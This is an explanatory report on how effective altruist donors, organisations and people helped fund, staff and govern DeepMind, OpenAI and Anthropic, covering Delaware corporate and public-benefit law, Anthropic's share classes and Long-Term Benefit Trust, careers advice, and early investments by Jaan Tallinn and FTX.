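# Effective altruism's influence on frontier AI companies: investors, boards, trusts and pledges

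## Effective altruism, the AI companies and the corporate law involved

Effective altruism (EA) is a philosophical and social movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to look for the ways of helping others that do the most good, then give money or choose careers accordingly. It has never been large, and one estimate puts donations to the charities it favoured at $416 million in 2019. Yet people and donors close to it helped to fund and govern three of the companies that build the most capable AI systems: DeepMind, OpenAI and above all Anthropic. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) gives figures that value the company at about $1.3 trillion at the end of that day, or $1.8 trillion counting shares it may still have to issue.

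People disagree about what the movement's involvement achieved. In 2023 Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders with the power to elect some of its directors, and predicted that the trust would lead to better decisions when they mattered most. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the company's 2026 prospectus that the trust still looks like a body for good governance in general rather than for AI safety in particular. A Los Angeles Times columnist, in *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), thought that shareholders were being asked to take the founders' good intentions on faith. Harsher critics hold that money and talent from people worried about safety mostly helped speed up a race that the donors feared.

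### From Oxford to AI risk

Toby Ord and William MacAskill, two Oxford philosophers, started Giving What We Can in 2009. It asks people to promise at least a tenth of their income, for life, to effective charities, though no court would enforce the promise. The moral argument goes back to a 1972 essay in which the philosopher Peter Singer held that it makes no moral difference whether the person one can help is a neighbour's child or a stranger in Bengal. If that is right, and some charities do far more than others with the same money, the choice of charity matters a great deal.

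A second Oxford group, 80,000 Hours, applied the same reasoning to jobs (the name is a rough count of the working hours in a career). In 2011 the two groups set up a shared legal entity and voted to call it the Centre for Effective Altruism. The movement took its name from there.

Most of the large donations came from Americans. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, grew out of a research project at GiveWell, a charity evaluator. Its main funders are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025, so accounts of earlier events use the older name. Sam Bankman-Fried was another major donor until his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022.

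The movement's early giving went largely to health charities in poor countries. Effective altruists often compare problems by importance (how much good a solution would do), tractability (how much of the problem extra resources would solve) and neglectedness (how little others already spend on it), and this method partly led them to AI. It does not restrict the beneficiaries to people now alive. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. For example, if the future could hold a trillion people, an action that cuts the chance of human extinction by one in a million saves, in expectation, a million lives (10¹² × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁶). Few health charities could match that. Ord made the case for taking such risks seriously in *The Precipice* (2020), and MacAskill argued for longtermism in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). AI ranked high by this method because it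 looked dangerous and, at the time, badly neglected.

The weak point is the one-in-a-million estimate. Researchers can test whether bed nets work, but they cannot run a trial of a grant meant to make extinction slightly less likely, and a small change in the estimate changes the result by millions of lives. Longtermists reply that a donor who refuses to guess has still decided where the money goes. People who expect AI to endanger those already living can avoid this dispute, since they can care about the risk without any view on the far future. Many effective altruists never turned to longtermism and still give to global health or to reducing the suffering of farmed animals.

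### The three companies

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with another of its research groups in 2023 to form Google DeepMind. Alphabet, Google's parent company, owns all of it, so investors cannot buy shares in DeepMind alone.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit in San Francisco and later added a for-profit arm to raise money. In October 2025 it turned that arm into a public benefit corporation controlled by the original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation then held roughly 26% and Microsoft roughly 27%, with employees and other investors holding the rest. Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s* lists Thrive Capital, Khosla Ventures, Nvidia and SoftBank among those investors. OpenAI has continued to raise money, so the 2025 percentages should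 not be treated as current holdings. The Paypers reported that in late 2026 it was seeking funds at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, with Dario Amodei as chief executive. The founders together own about 10% of the company, according to a Reuters calculation in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). The largest corporate shareholders are Amazon and Google, which also supply Anthropic with computing power. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* put Amazon's stake after the listing at 14.7% and Google's at 13.7%. Neither stake carries a vote.

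### Boards, votes and duties

Anthropic, like most large American companies, is a Delaware corporation, so Delaware's statute sets its default rules. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, a board of directors manages the company's affairs or directs those who do. In practice, the board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive and approves the largest decisions, but does not run the business from day to day. A group with a majority of board seats can therefore replace the management, while a group with one seat can argue and ask for information, but the other directors can outvote it.

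Stockholders elect the directors. The Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* subchapter calls for an annual election, with one vote per share unless the company's charter (its founding legal document, formally the certificate of incorporation) provides otherwise. The candidates with the most votes win. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can usually remove a director at any time, with or without cause. If the directors serve staggered terms, stockholders need cause by default.

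A charter can change nearly all of this by creating classes of shares. The Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends* subchapter lets a class have full, limited or no voting rights, so a person can own much of a company's value without having a vote. A charter can also give one class the right to elect particular directors, and only the holders of that class can then remove those directors without cause.

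Anthropic uses all of these options. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the public buys Class A shares with one vote each, which together carry 49.9% of the votes on general stockholder matters. A company belonging to the founders holds a single Class F share with the other 50.1%. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a Class T share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which carry no votes.

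Directors also owe the corporation and its stockholders fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to put someone else's interests ahead of their own. The main ones are care (to inform themselves before they decide) and loyalty (not to use the position for private gain). Lawyers disagree about how far the directors of an ordinary company may favour customers or the public at the stockholders' expense. In Delaware, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026), they may weigh those other interests only to the extent that doing so also benefits the stockholders financially. Anthropic says that, in practice, all the pressure on directors is to raise the share price, because only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them and many receive part of their pay in stock.

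A nonprofit corporation has no stockholders, so no investor could vote out the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit, who chose their own successors. The main outside check on a charity's board is the state attorney general.

### What a public benefit corporation must do

Delaware created the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013 for businesses that want to make money and also pursue a stated public purpose. According to Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*, nearly two dozen PBCs now trade on public markets or plan to. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the charter. The public benefit in Anthropic's charter is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term good of humanity.

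Anthropic has described this law as permitting its directors to strike such a balance. The statute is stronger than that on its face, since it says that the board "shall" manage the company in a balanced way. Anthropic's weaker word is nevertheless a fair description of how the law works, because the same subchapter makes the duty very hard to enforce:

- The directors owe no duty to the people the public benefit is meant to help. A member of the public who thinks that Anthropic has endangered humanity cannot sue its board for failing to balance.
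- A director who is informed and has no conflict of interest satisfies the duty unless the decision is one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Very few decisions are that bad.
- Where there is no conflict of interest, a failure to balance does not count as disloyalty or bad faith unless the charter says so. Delaware companies can excuse directors from paying damages for most other failings, so a director who balances badly will rarely pay for it.
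- The company must report on its progress at least every two years, but only to stockholders, and the board sets the objectives and the standards of measurement. The law leaves publication and outside certification optional.

Only stockholders with enough shares can sue over the balance. In a private company they need 2% of the outstanding stock. In a listed company they need 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the first day's closing price, 2% of Anthropic's stock was worth around $26 billion, while $2 million worth was about 20,600 shares. Listing has therefore made such a suit possible for many more stockholders, though they still have to get past the protections above.

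Courts have said little about any of this. The first written decision on what directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) owe stockholders when control changes hands came on 29 July 2026, in *Drakes Landing*. The case concerned MPower Financing, a lender to international students that was short of cash. Two of its existing lenders offered a rescue on terms that could raise their stake from about 25% to about 85%, at $2.25 a share. Investors had paid $15.50 in 2021. Other stockholders sued, saying the directors had not looked hard enough for a better offer.

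Under the *Revlon* rule, directors who sell control of an ordinary company must try to get stockholders the best price reasonably available. The court dismissed the suit, holding that this rule cannot apply to a PBC, whose directors must also weigh other interests. The board of an AI company that is a PBC could therefore, in principle, reject the highest bidder because it seemed careless about safety, and stockholders could not win a suit merely by showing that the board had refused a higher price.

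However, as Cooley points out, MPower's directors won because the plaintiffs had complained only about the search for a better price and never alleged a failure to balance. Nobody had to show that the directors had considered the students, so the case was not a victory for public purposes. The same protection would cover a board that considered safety briefly and then chose the money. The decision also comes from a trial court, which left open whether a stricter test might apply in a later case.

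PBC status is easier to give up than it once was. Since 2020, Delaware has not required a supermajority (a share of the votes well above half) for a company to become a PBC or stop being one. The Los Angeles Times counted 42 uses of the phrase "Company Purpose" in Anthropic's prospectus and noted its warning that the company cannot assure anyone that it will achieve that purpose. Anthropic said in 2023 that it added the trust because PBC status was not enough for the problems it foresaw.

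### Three kinds of tie

Writers often call a person or company "EA-linked" without saying what the link is. The term can mean that someone identifies as an effective altruist, has taken money from donors who do, or shares worries about AI that are common among effective altruists. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

Whether someone is an effective altruist is hardest to establish, because the movement has no membership roll. The closest substitute is the list of people who have signed the Giving What We Can pledge. It includes some people at Anthropic, but someone can sign out of concern for malaria and have no opinion about AI. An executive's silence doesn't prove much either, because after FTX collapsed, a careful executive had good reason to avoid the label whatever he or she believed.

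Investments are better documented, but it is easy to infer too much from them. An investment shows that the donor thought the company worth backing, but not that its founders shared the donor's philosophy. It gives the donor influence only if it comes with something more, such as votes, a board seat or a contractual right. Amazon's stake in Anthropic is worth well over $100 billion but does not let Amazon elect any directors. A far smaller investment that came with a board seat could give the investor more influence.

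Concern about AI risk is older than effective altruism. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote about machines that would design better machines and leave human intelligence far behind, with the condition that the first be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. The Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was founded in 2000 and began working on the safety of advanced AI within a few years. Legg finished a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence in 2008, a year before Giving What We Can was founded. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2015 and later called MacAskill's book a close match for his philosophy, but he has never joined the movement.

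The communities did mix from the late 2000s onward, in the same online forums and around the same few institutes, which makes influence hard to trace. Anthropic's founders, for example, left OpenAI because they feared it was not on course to develop AI safely, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). They had given much the same reason three years earlier in Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*. Either an effective altruist or a reader of Good might well have left for that reason.

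## How people moved between effective altruist organisations and AI companies

People mostly move from effective altruism to AI companies through ordinary networking. Someone starts to worry about AI, perhaps after joining a student group, and meets others with the same worry at a conference or through a career adviser. Some of those people work at AI companies, and an introduction or a fellowship leads to a job. The new employee stays in touch with old friends, so the next applicant may well know somebody at the company. The companies do not publish how many of their staff came this way, and the evidence comes from conference registrations, published advice and individual careers.

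### Conferences, job boards and friends

The movement has held conferences since 2013. One of the 2015 events took place at Google in Mountain View, California, and included a panel on whether artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most mental work) might threaten human survival. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported that nearly 30 Anthropic employees, including three recruiters, had registered for one of the movement's conferences in San Francisco in early 2026. That was more than twice the total from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's Superintelligence Labs.

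The gap is large, but it comes from a single event in San Francisco, where Anthropic has its headquarters. Google DeepMind's main office is in London, which probably kept its number down, but OpenAI is also based in San Francisco, so location doesn't explain its lower number. Registering for a conference doesn't make someone an effective altruist, and the recruiters may have been interested in the movement only as a source of candidates. Still, a company that sends three recruiters to a conference expects to find people worth hiring there.

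The movement also advertises jobs at these companies. *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board* has listed an OpenAI job modelling catastrophic risks from advanced AI, with a salary of $325,000, and classed it as offering direct high impact on an important cause. Fellowships also connect people early in their careers with AI companies. MATS, for example, pairs new safety researchers with mentors, some of whom work at these companies and can assess them as possible recruits.

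Friendships are harder to measure, but people at Anthropic talk about them openly. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, wrote in 2026 that "a lot of our employees are socially integrated into the AI safety community".

### What 80,000 Hours advises

80,000 Hours, the movement's careers group, has published advice since 2023 on whether to work at a frontier AI company. Its current verdict, in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), is "it's complicated". The group also offers free one-on-one calls and introduces people to others working on AI safety.

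The argument against working at AI companies is that most jobs there make the company more successful and so bring powerful AI sooner, which leaves less time to make it safe. 80,000 Hours therefore tells readers to avoid research aimed at more powerful models, along with sales, marketing, fundraising and human resources, unless they trust the company's leaders enough to "feel awesome" about helping them. It makes an exception for jobs aimed directly at reducing the risk, such as safety research or protecting models from theft. Such work can be useful even at a company that is making things worse overall, and people may do it better there because AI companies have the best models and the most computing power.

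People often defend taking the other jobs by saying that somebody else would do them anyway. 80,000 Hours finds this argument weak. A company that offers someone a job presumably expects that person to do it better than the next candidate, and the high salaries and fast hiring suggest that good people are scarce. If that is right, the movement speeds up AI companies by sending them strong candidates, even if the candidates don't intend this.

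Another defence is that one more researcher hardly matters. 80,000 Hours quoted an anonymous adviser who estimated that one person would add about one part in 6,000 to the field, based on the roughly 6,000 authors at a large AI conference in 2021. The adviser thought the experience gained would be worth far more to safety. 80,000 Hours is wary of this argument because people could use it to excuse almost any harmful job, but does not rule it out.

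80,000 Hours' advice used to be more favourable to working at leading AI companies. An earlier version, *Should you work at a leading AI company?*, warned of "substantial harm in some cases", but the first drawback it listed was how hard the jobs were to get. The first drawback in the current version is the risk of contributing to AI that could cause extreme harm. The earlier version also listed the chance to shape a company's approach to governance and security as an advantage. 80,000 Hours now says that wanting to influence a company's culture or decisions probably shouldn't be a big reason to join.

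80,000 Hours and Koehler (2024) wrote in a cross-post of *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* that events since the first version had made 80,000 Hours more concerned about jobs at these companies. The revised review mainly cites OpenAI, where the board had failed to remove the chief executive and several senior safety staff had resigned. 80,000 Hours also narrowed its OpenAI job listings to security and direct safety work. Earlier in 2024, it had defended listing jobs outside safety, arguing that they could be the best career step for some readers.

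Some people in the movement think the advice still does damage. One critic argued that it gave the most ethically motivated researchers permission to take company jobs when they might otherwise have accepted academic salaries, which weakened universities as potential independent critics. Others say nobody should work at these companies, because none has a workable plan for controlling AI smarter than people.

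### Individual careers

Karnofsky left finance in 2007 to start GiveWell with Elie Hassenfeld, later co-founded Open Philanthropy, and sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. After a period at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy think tank, he joined Anthropic in January 2025. Anthropic did not announce the hire. Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* that he was working on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of more powerful models, and that he answered to Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer. A year later he led work on a new version of the policy.

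Karnofsky was close to Anthropic's founders long before he joined the company. He had been housemates with Dario Amodei and the safety researcher Paul Christiano while both men were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. He later married Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, and the couple lived with Dario while they were engaged. Anthropic might have hired him without these ties, since he had spent years on AI risk and was an obvious candidate. But one of the main funders of work on AI risk had family and personal ties to the future heads of an AI company, which would not appear in a list of grants or shareholders.

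Dario Amodei's connection to effective altruism began with global poverty. He signed the Giving What We Can pledge in 2010 as a student and, according to Infobae, publicly explained how he had allocated a $10,000 donation to VillageReach, a charity that improves access to vaccines. In WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Kaplan recalls that as doctoral students the two shared a car to an event for holders of an academic fellowship and talked all the way about which charities could do the most good. The story suggests that their friendship and their interest in effective giving developed together, well before either man ran a company.

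Amanda Askell, another early signatory, is a philosopher who wrote her doctoral thesis on ethics in infinite worlds and was once married to William MacAskill. She worked at OpenAI before joining Anthropic, where she wrote the principles that guide how its model Claude behaves. Ben Mann, one of Anthropic's seven co-founders, published a blog post called "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist" in 2019, two years before the company was founded.

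Such moves continued in late 2025, when Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic after almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, much of it spent studying whether AI might seize power. Forethought describes him as now working on Claude's character. He published his doubts when he moved. He put the chance that the kind of technology Anthropic builds destroys humanity's future in double digits, and thought the company might play an important part in such a disaster. He joined because he judged Anthropic more likely to help than to harm, and because he thought he could do useful work there even if that judgment was wrong. He also took seriously the complaint that Anthropic was absorbing too much of the safety community's talent, and accepted that he was adding to the problem.

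OpenAI and Google DeepMind have hired from the same circles. Christiano led safety research on language models at OpenAI, then left in 2021 to start a nonprofit. Leopold Aschenbrenner helped run the Future Fund, the grantmaking arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Foundation, and later joined an OpenAI safety team. Allan Dafoe went to DeepMind from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group with roots in the same Oxford institutes as the movement. Neel Nanda, who leads a DeepMind research team, has given advice on 80,000 Hours' podcast about working at an AI company.

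At other AI companies, people from effective altruist organisations mostly worked on safety or policy, under chief executives from outside the movement. At Anthropic, people with ties to the movement founded and run the company. This difference in seniority probably matters more than any difference in how many such people each company employed.

### What Anthropic's leaders say about the movement

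Anthropic's leaders play down the connection. The Standard's *Effective Altruism* reported in October 2026 that Dario Amodei says he is not part of effective altruism. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025, "I'm not the expert on effective altruism", and said she did not identify with what she called "a bit of an outdated term". Askell told the same magazine that she had certainly met effective altruists at Anthropic, but that "it's not a theme of the organization or anything". In a later interview, Daniela Amodei was less dismissive, comparing her position to that of someone who shares parts of a political ideology without having a political affiliation.

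These remarks can be read as accurate. The movement that Dario Amodei joined in 2010 was a small group giving money to fight poverty. The pledge mentioned only poverty in developing countries until 2014, when new wording let signatories support other causes, including work on catastrophic risks. Someone could keep giving a tenth of their income and feel no attachment to what the movement later became, and other early signatories have drifted away from it. A person can also believe that evidence should guide charity without joining a social movement.

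The other reading is that the label became a liability after FTX collapsed. A court sentenced Bankman-Fried, an early investor in Anthropic, to 25 years in prison for fraud in 2024. La Opinión's *Detrás del temor a la IA en Silicon Valley hay una filosofía* (2026) reports that official US Defense Department accounts had circulated the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Any company that wanted government customers therefore also had a political reason to avoid the label.

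Both readings can be true of the same person, but they do not fit every remark equally well. Outsiders cannot contradict Daniela Amodei about what she identifies with, but her claim to lack expertise is much harder to accept, because her husband co-founded two of the movement's central institutions and the couple's 2017 wedding website described them both as excited about effective altruism. "Outdated" is also an odd word for a movement whose conferences Anthropic's recruiters attend. Askell's remark may be fair as a description of daily life in the office, but it would mislead a stranger about the company's origins. An Anthropic employee who does identify as an effective altruist gave a more balanced account at the time, saying that the company had far more of the movement's flavour than almost any other large firm but far less than an actual effective altruist organisation.

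By late 2026, Anthropic and the AI safety movement that had helped to create it had cooled towards each other. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes their split as acrimonious.

### Why counting members misleads

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees when it went public. The Financial Times counted more than 60 current and former staff who had signed the 10% pledge, according to Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*. Sixty people would be about 1% of the workforce even if all of them still worked there. The conference registrants would be about half of one percent, though the company was smaller when they registered. On these figures, effective altruists are a tiny minority of staff, and rapid hiring will keep shrinking their share even if none of them leave.

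However, a percentage counts every employee equally, regardless of influence. The signatories include three of the seven founders and, according to Madata's *Η Anthropic, η «υπόσχεση του 10%» και ο Αποτελεσματικός Αλτρουισμός*, Dario Amodei's chief of staff, Avital Balwit. A few early employees can set a company's purpose, choose its next hires and establish its habits before thousands of others join. The list also omits sympathisers who never signed.

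Overcounting effective altruists is just as easy as undercounting them. *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (Shultz, 2026) divides Anthropic's newly rich into open effective altruists, those "hiding in plain sight" and the merely curious. Hidden effective altruists may well exist, but the second group cannot support an estimate because no evidence could ever show that someone does not belong in it.

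Even a complete count of these moves would not show what caused them. People who fear AI are more likely to attend effective altruist conferences and also more likely to want a job at a company that talks about safety, so the two would be correlated even if the conferences changed nobody's mind. Many came to fear AI through other routes, such as rationalism, an online community that formed around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and shares many members with effective altruism. When Jan Leike, who had led a safety team at OpenAI, moved to Anthropic in 2024 to do similar work, Fortune (2024) took it as a sign that a company's commitment to safety could now win over researchers to whom rivals were offering packages of up to $10 million. Both that commitment and the pay can attract researchers who are not effective altruists.

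AI companies can also influence the effective altruists who join them. 80,000 Hours warns recruits that colleagues may sway them for reasons they would not endorse on reflection, and suggests that they keep friends outside the company and enough savings to quit. An effective altruist who joined Anthropic in 2021 may now think much like everyone else there, but would still appear in the count.

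## Early investors in DeepMind and Anthropic

Anthropic raised about $704 million in its first two funding rounds, in 2021 and 2022, and people close to effective altruism supplied most of it. Sam Bankman-Fried contributed the most, $500 million, using money that belonged to customers of his cryptocurrency exchange. Jaan Tallinn, who led the first round, had earlier backed DeepMind. He invested in both companies because he feared advanced AI, and he later said the strategy had failed.

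### What an early investor gives and gets

A company that trains AI models has to pay for researchers and computing power long before it has much to sell. It usually raises the money by selling new shares in rounds, which are customarily named Series A, Series B and so on. Early investors provide money when few others will, and accept a good chance of losing all of it.

In return, the investor pays a low price per share and usually gets preferred stock, whose holders get paid before ordinary shareholders if the company is sold or closes. The investor may also bargain for a board seat or a veto over decisions such as a sale. Founders tend to take calls from their first investors, though no contract requires it.

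Investors lose much of this influence through dilution. Suppose an investor owns 20 of a company's 100 shares, and the company sells 25 new shares to somebody else. The investor now owns 20 of 125 shares, so the stake has fallen from 20% to 16%. If the buyer paid a fair price, the investor is no poorer, because the company now has the buyer's cash, but any votes the shares carry count for less. Dilution does not weaken a board seat or veto written into a contract, although later investors with far more money often insist on renegotiating such rights.

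People who invest in an AI company for the sake of safety have the most influence when it is small and has built nothing dangerous, and much less by the time its models are worth worrying about.

### DeepMind's ethics board and bid for independence

Tallinn is an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype. According to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, he was sceptical about the dangers of AI until March 2009, when he spent four hours in a San Francisco airport restaurant with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He later invested more than $100 million in over 100 startups, and said he wanted "to displace money that doesn't care". He also told the Estonian newspaper Äripäev, as reported in CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo*, that he invests in AI companies so that he can be there and talk to people.

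At DeepMind he could do more than talk, because he was an early investor and sat on the board. Elon Musk, another early investor, likewise said he had invested mainly to keep an eye on AI.

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders used the sale to ask for safeguards, and Google agreed to set up an ethics board to oversee how it used the company's technology. Google never announced the board's members, and outsiders never learned of any decision it made. Google now owned every share, so Tallinn and the other early investors, who had been best placed to complain, had been paid in cash and no longer had votes. The founders could still threaten to resign, but they were now Google's employees.

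DeepMind's leaders spent several years trying to regain some independence from Google. They wanted a separate legal structure, similar to those nonprofits use, arguing that a single corporation should not control the most powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021. DeepMind had little bargaining power because it relied on Google to fund its research. Its accounts for 2019 show a loss of £477 million, and Google's parent company wrote off £1.1 billion of its debts that year.

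Having investors like Tallinn may have encouraged the founders to ask for an ethics board, but they may not have needed encouragement, since Shane Legg had been writing about the dangers of superintelligence before DeepMind existed. Either way, the safeguard depended on Google's willingness to honour it. Google would have found it harder to ignore a veto over the sale or a permanent right for outsiders to appoint directors, but few buyers would pay hundreds of millions of dollars for a company on those terms.

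### Anthropic's Series A

Tallinn met Dario Amodei through Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute. While Amodei worked at OpenAI, the two met regularly and Tallinn offered to fund safety research there. Open Philanthropy had made OpenAI a large grant, but Tallinn ended up giving it nothing. Semafor reported that when Tallinn heard during the pandemic that Amodei was leaving to start a company, he contacted him immediately.

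Anthropic announced its $124 million Series A in May 2021. Tallinn led the round, and the other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a funder with ties to effective altruism. Rzeczpospolita's *Estoński miliarder przewidział potęgę Anthropic. Teraz może zostać jednym z największych wygranych* mistakenly says Tallinn invested the whole amount. Forbes estimates that he put about $60 million into Anthropic over two rounds, according to CzechCrunch. Moskovitz and his wife have since moved their stake to a nonprofit, WFTV reported.

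Sources disagree on Anthropic's valuation in the round. Äripäev's *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025) puts it at $623 million, while NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity* gives about $461 million, citing the data company PitchBook. If both figures include the new cash, the investors together got about 20% of the company at the first valuation or 27% at the second. Neither article says how much of this went to Tallinn, who told Äripäev only that several later rounds had diluted his holding considerably.

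People familiar with the investment told CNBC that Tallinn did not expect Anthropic to make a profit. Although he went on to make billions, the claim is plausible because Anthropic had no product in 2021 and its founders were telling investors that safety might come before sales.

Lead investors often join the board, but Tallinn wanted someone he trusted to do it instead. He argued for Luke Muehlhauser, a former executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who worked at Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser joined the board and stayed until 2024. By then it had five members, four of them elected by shareholders with voting stock, according to Time. Tallinn had secured a sympathetic director, but the other members could outvote that director. The early investors had also accepted a first version of what became the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so they knew outsiders would one day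 choose some of the directors.

### Tallinn's doubts about investing in AI

Tallinn had misgivings from the beginning. He thought it was great to have a company focused on safety, but he told Semafor that "this is proliferation", since one more competitor might speed up everyone else.

The limits of Tallinn's influence became clear in March 2023, when Anthropic did not sign an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded. The letter asked AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, said the company had a policy of not signing petitions. Tallinn was disappointed in Anthropic and the other companies he had funded. "Plan A failed," he said, and complained that people who worried about AI in private were avoiding any public step that would address the problem.

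He still considered Anthropic far more careful than its rivals, and praised it for delaying the release of its chatbot, Claude, over safety concerns. But he wasn't sure that Anthropic, or anyone, should be building such systems. He had come to think that governments should cap the computing power companies may use to train a model. In October 2025 he signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it.

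Forbes estimates his stake at 1.15% of Anthropic. CzechCrunch values that stake at $15.6 billion at the listing price of $83 a share, about 260 times what he invested. He could not sell immediately because early shareholders had to hold their shares for some months after the listing.

His warnings seem sincere, since a pause, a cap on computing power and a ban on superintelligence would all have threatened the value of his shares. He can more fairly be criticized for helping to fund the danger he warned about, a contradiction he has acknowledged. With his profit, he can now answer that criticism in a way he could not in 2021. If he spends several billion dollars on making AI safer, the money may matter more than anything he could have achieved as a shareholder.

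### FTX and the Series B

Anthropic raised $580 million in its second round in April 2022, including $500 million from Bankman-Fried's companies. He was then a celebrated effective altruist who had promised to give away most of his fortune. Anthropic's announcement also named two of his colleagues, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, as investors, along with Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. Tallinn had reportedly once lent about $100 million to Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, and recalled most of it in 2018.

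Sources give different dates for the payment. Unchained reported that FTX's lawyers told the bankruptcy court a subsidiary called Clifton Bay had paid the $500 million in October 2021. Protos' *Amazon's $190B Anthropic stake has links to SBF* gives April 2022, when the round closed. FTX may have paid before Anthropic issued the shares, which would explain both dates.

When Sam Bankman-Fried invested in Anthropic, nobody had reason to think the money belonged to somebody else. FTX collapsed in November 2022, when customers rushed to withdraw their deposits and the company was $8 billion short. Bankman-Fried had spent the missing money on luxury property, political donations and investments in startups such as Anthropic, according to HeadTopics' *Sam Bankman-Fried Missed $35 Billion Anthropic Windfall After FTX Sold Stake*. A jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy a year later.

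Bankman-Fried still maintains that FTX had enough assets to repay everyone, and he cited the Anthropic shares in an appeal to the US Supreme Court in September 2026. Lewis Kaplan, the judge who sentenced him, had already answered this argument by comparing him to a thief who takes his loot to Las Vegas and wins. Anthropic's later success does not change the fact that FTX's customers had not agreed to risk their deposits on a young AI company.

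Bankman-Fried's $500 million investment gave him very little power over Anthropic. Dario Amodei told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in 2025 that he had seen enough warning signs to give Bankman-Fried only non-voting shares and keep him off the board. Amodei had an incentive to say this after the fraud, but the terms of the investment are consistent with his account. Bankman-Fried bought more than an eighth of the company without voting rights, which suggests that he either trusted the founders or did not care much about control.

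### What happened to FTX's stake

News reports give different figures for FTX's original stake in Anthropic. CoinDesk's *FTX to Sell $884M of Anthropic Shares to Two Dozen Institutional Investors* (2024) says 8%, while Minfin's *FTX продала акції Anthropic за $1,34 млрд* (2026) says 13.56%. The higher figure is almost certainly right. FTX received about 44.54 million shares, according to iProUP's *FTX vendió su participación en Anthropic para pagar deudas*, and Notice.co's *Anthropic Report* (2024) lists a Series B price of $11.2261, which makes the stake worth about $500 million. If that was 13.56% of the company, Anthropic was worth $3.7 billion in 2022, which is consistent with the value of about $4 billion at which it raised money a year later. An 8% stake would mean Anthropic was already worth $6.25 billion in 2022.

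The 8% figure comes from early 2024, after FTX's stake had shrunk. The company's total number of shares at each date follows from dividing FTX's shares by its percentage:

| Date | FTX's shares | All shares (approx.) | FTX's percentage | Price per share | Value of FTX's shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series B, April 2022 | 44.54 million | 328 million | 13.56% | $11.23 | $500 million |
| Series C, May 2023 | 44.54 million | 368 million | 12.1% | $11.23 | $500 million |
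| January 2024 | 44.54 million | 568 million | 7.84% | $30.00 | $1.34 billion |
| Listing, November 2026 (if kept) | 445.4 million | 17.8 billion | 2.5% | $83.00 | $37.0 billion |

The Series C row adds only the roughly 40 million shares that Notice.co lists for that round, and leaves out any that employees received. The last two rows include shares that Anthropic had promised but not yet issued. The number of shares jumps in the final row partly because Anthropic split each share into ten in September 2026, which did not change anyone's percentage or wealth.

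FTX's percentage stake in Anthropic fell at every step, and by January 2024 it had shrunk by more than two fifths. The shares never lost value during that time, and by then they were worth 2.7 times as much as at the start.

The lawyers and managers winding up FTX first tried to sell its Anthropic shares in 2023, but the attempt fell through. They tried again in early 2024, hoping to benefit from excitement about AI and avoid further dilution. Avoiding dilution was a weak reason to sell, since new investors would also be adding cash to the company. A group of customers objected to the sale, and Judge John Dorsey approved it after the two sides compromised, according to ABI, an organisation for bankruptcy professionals.

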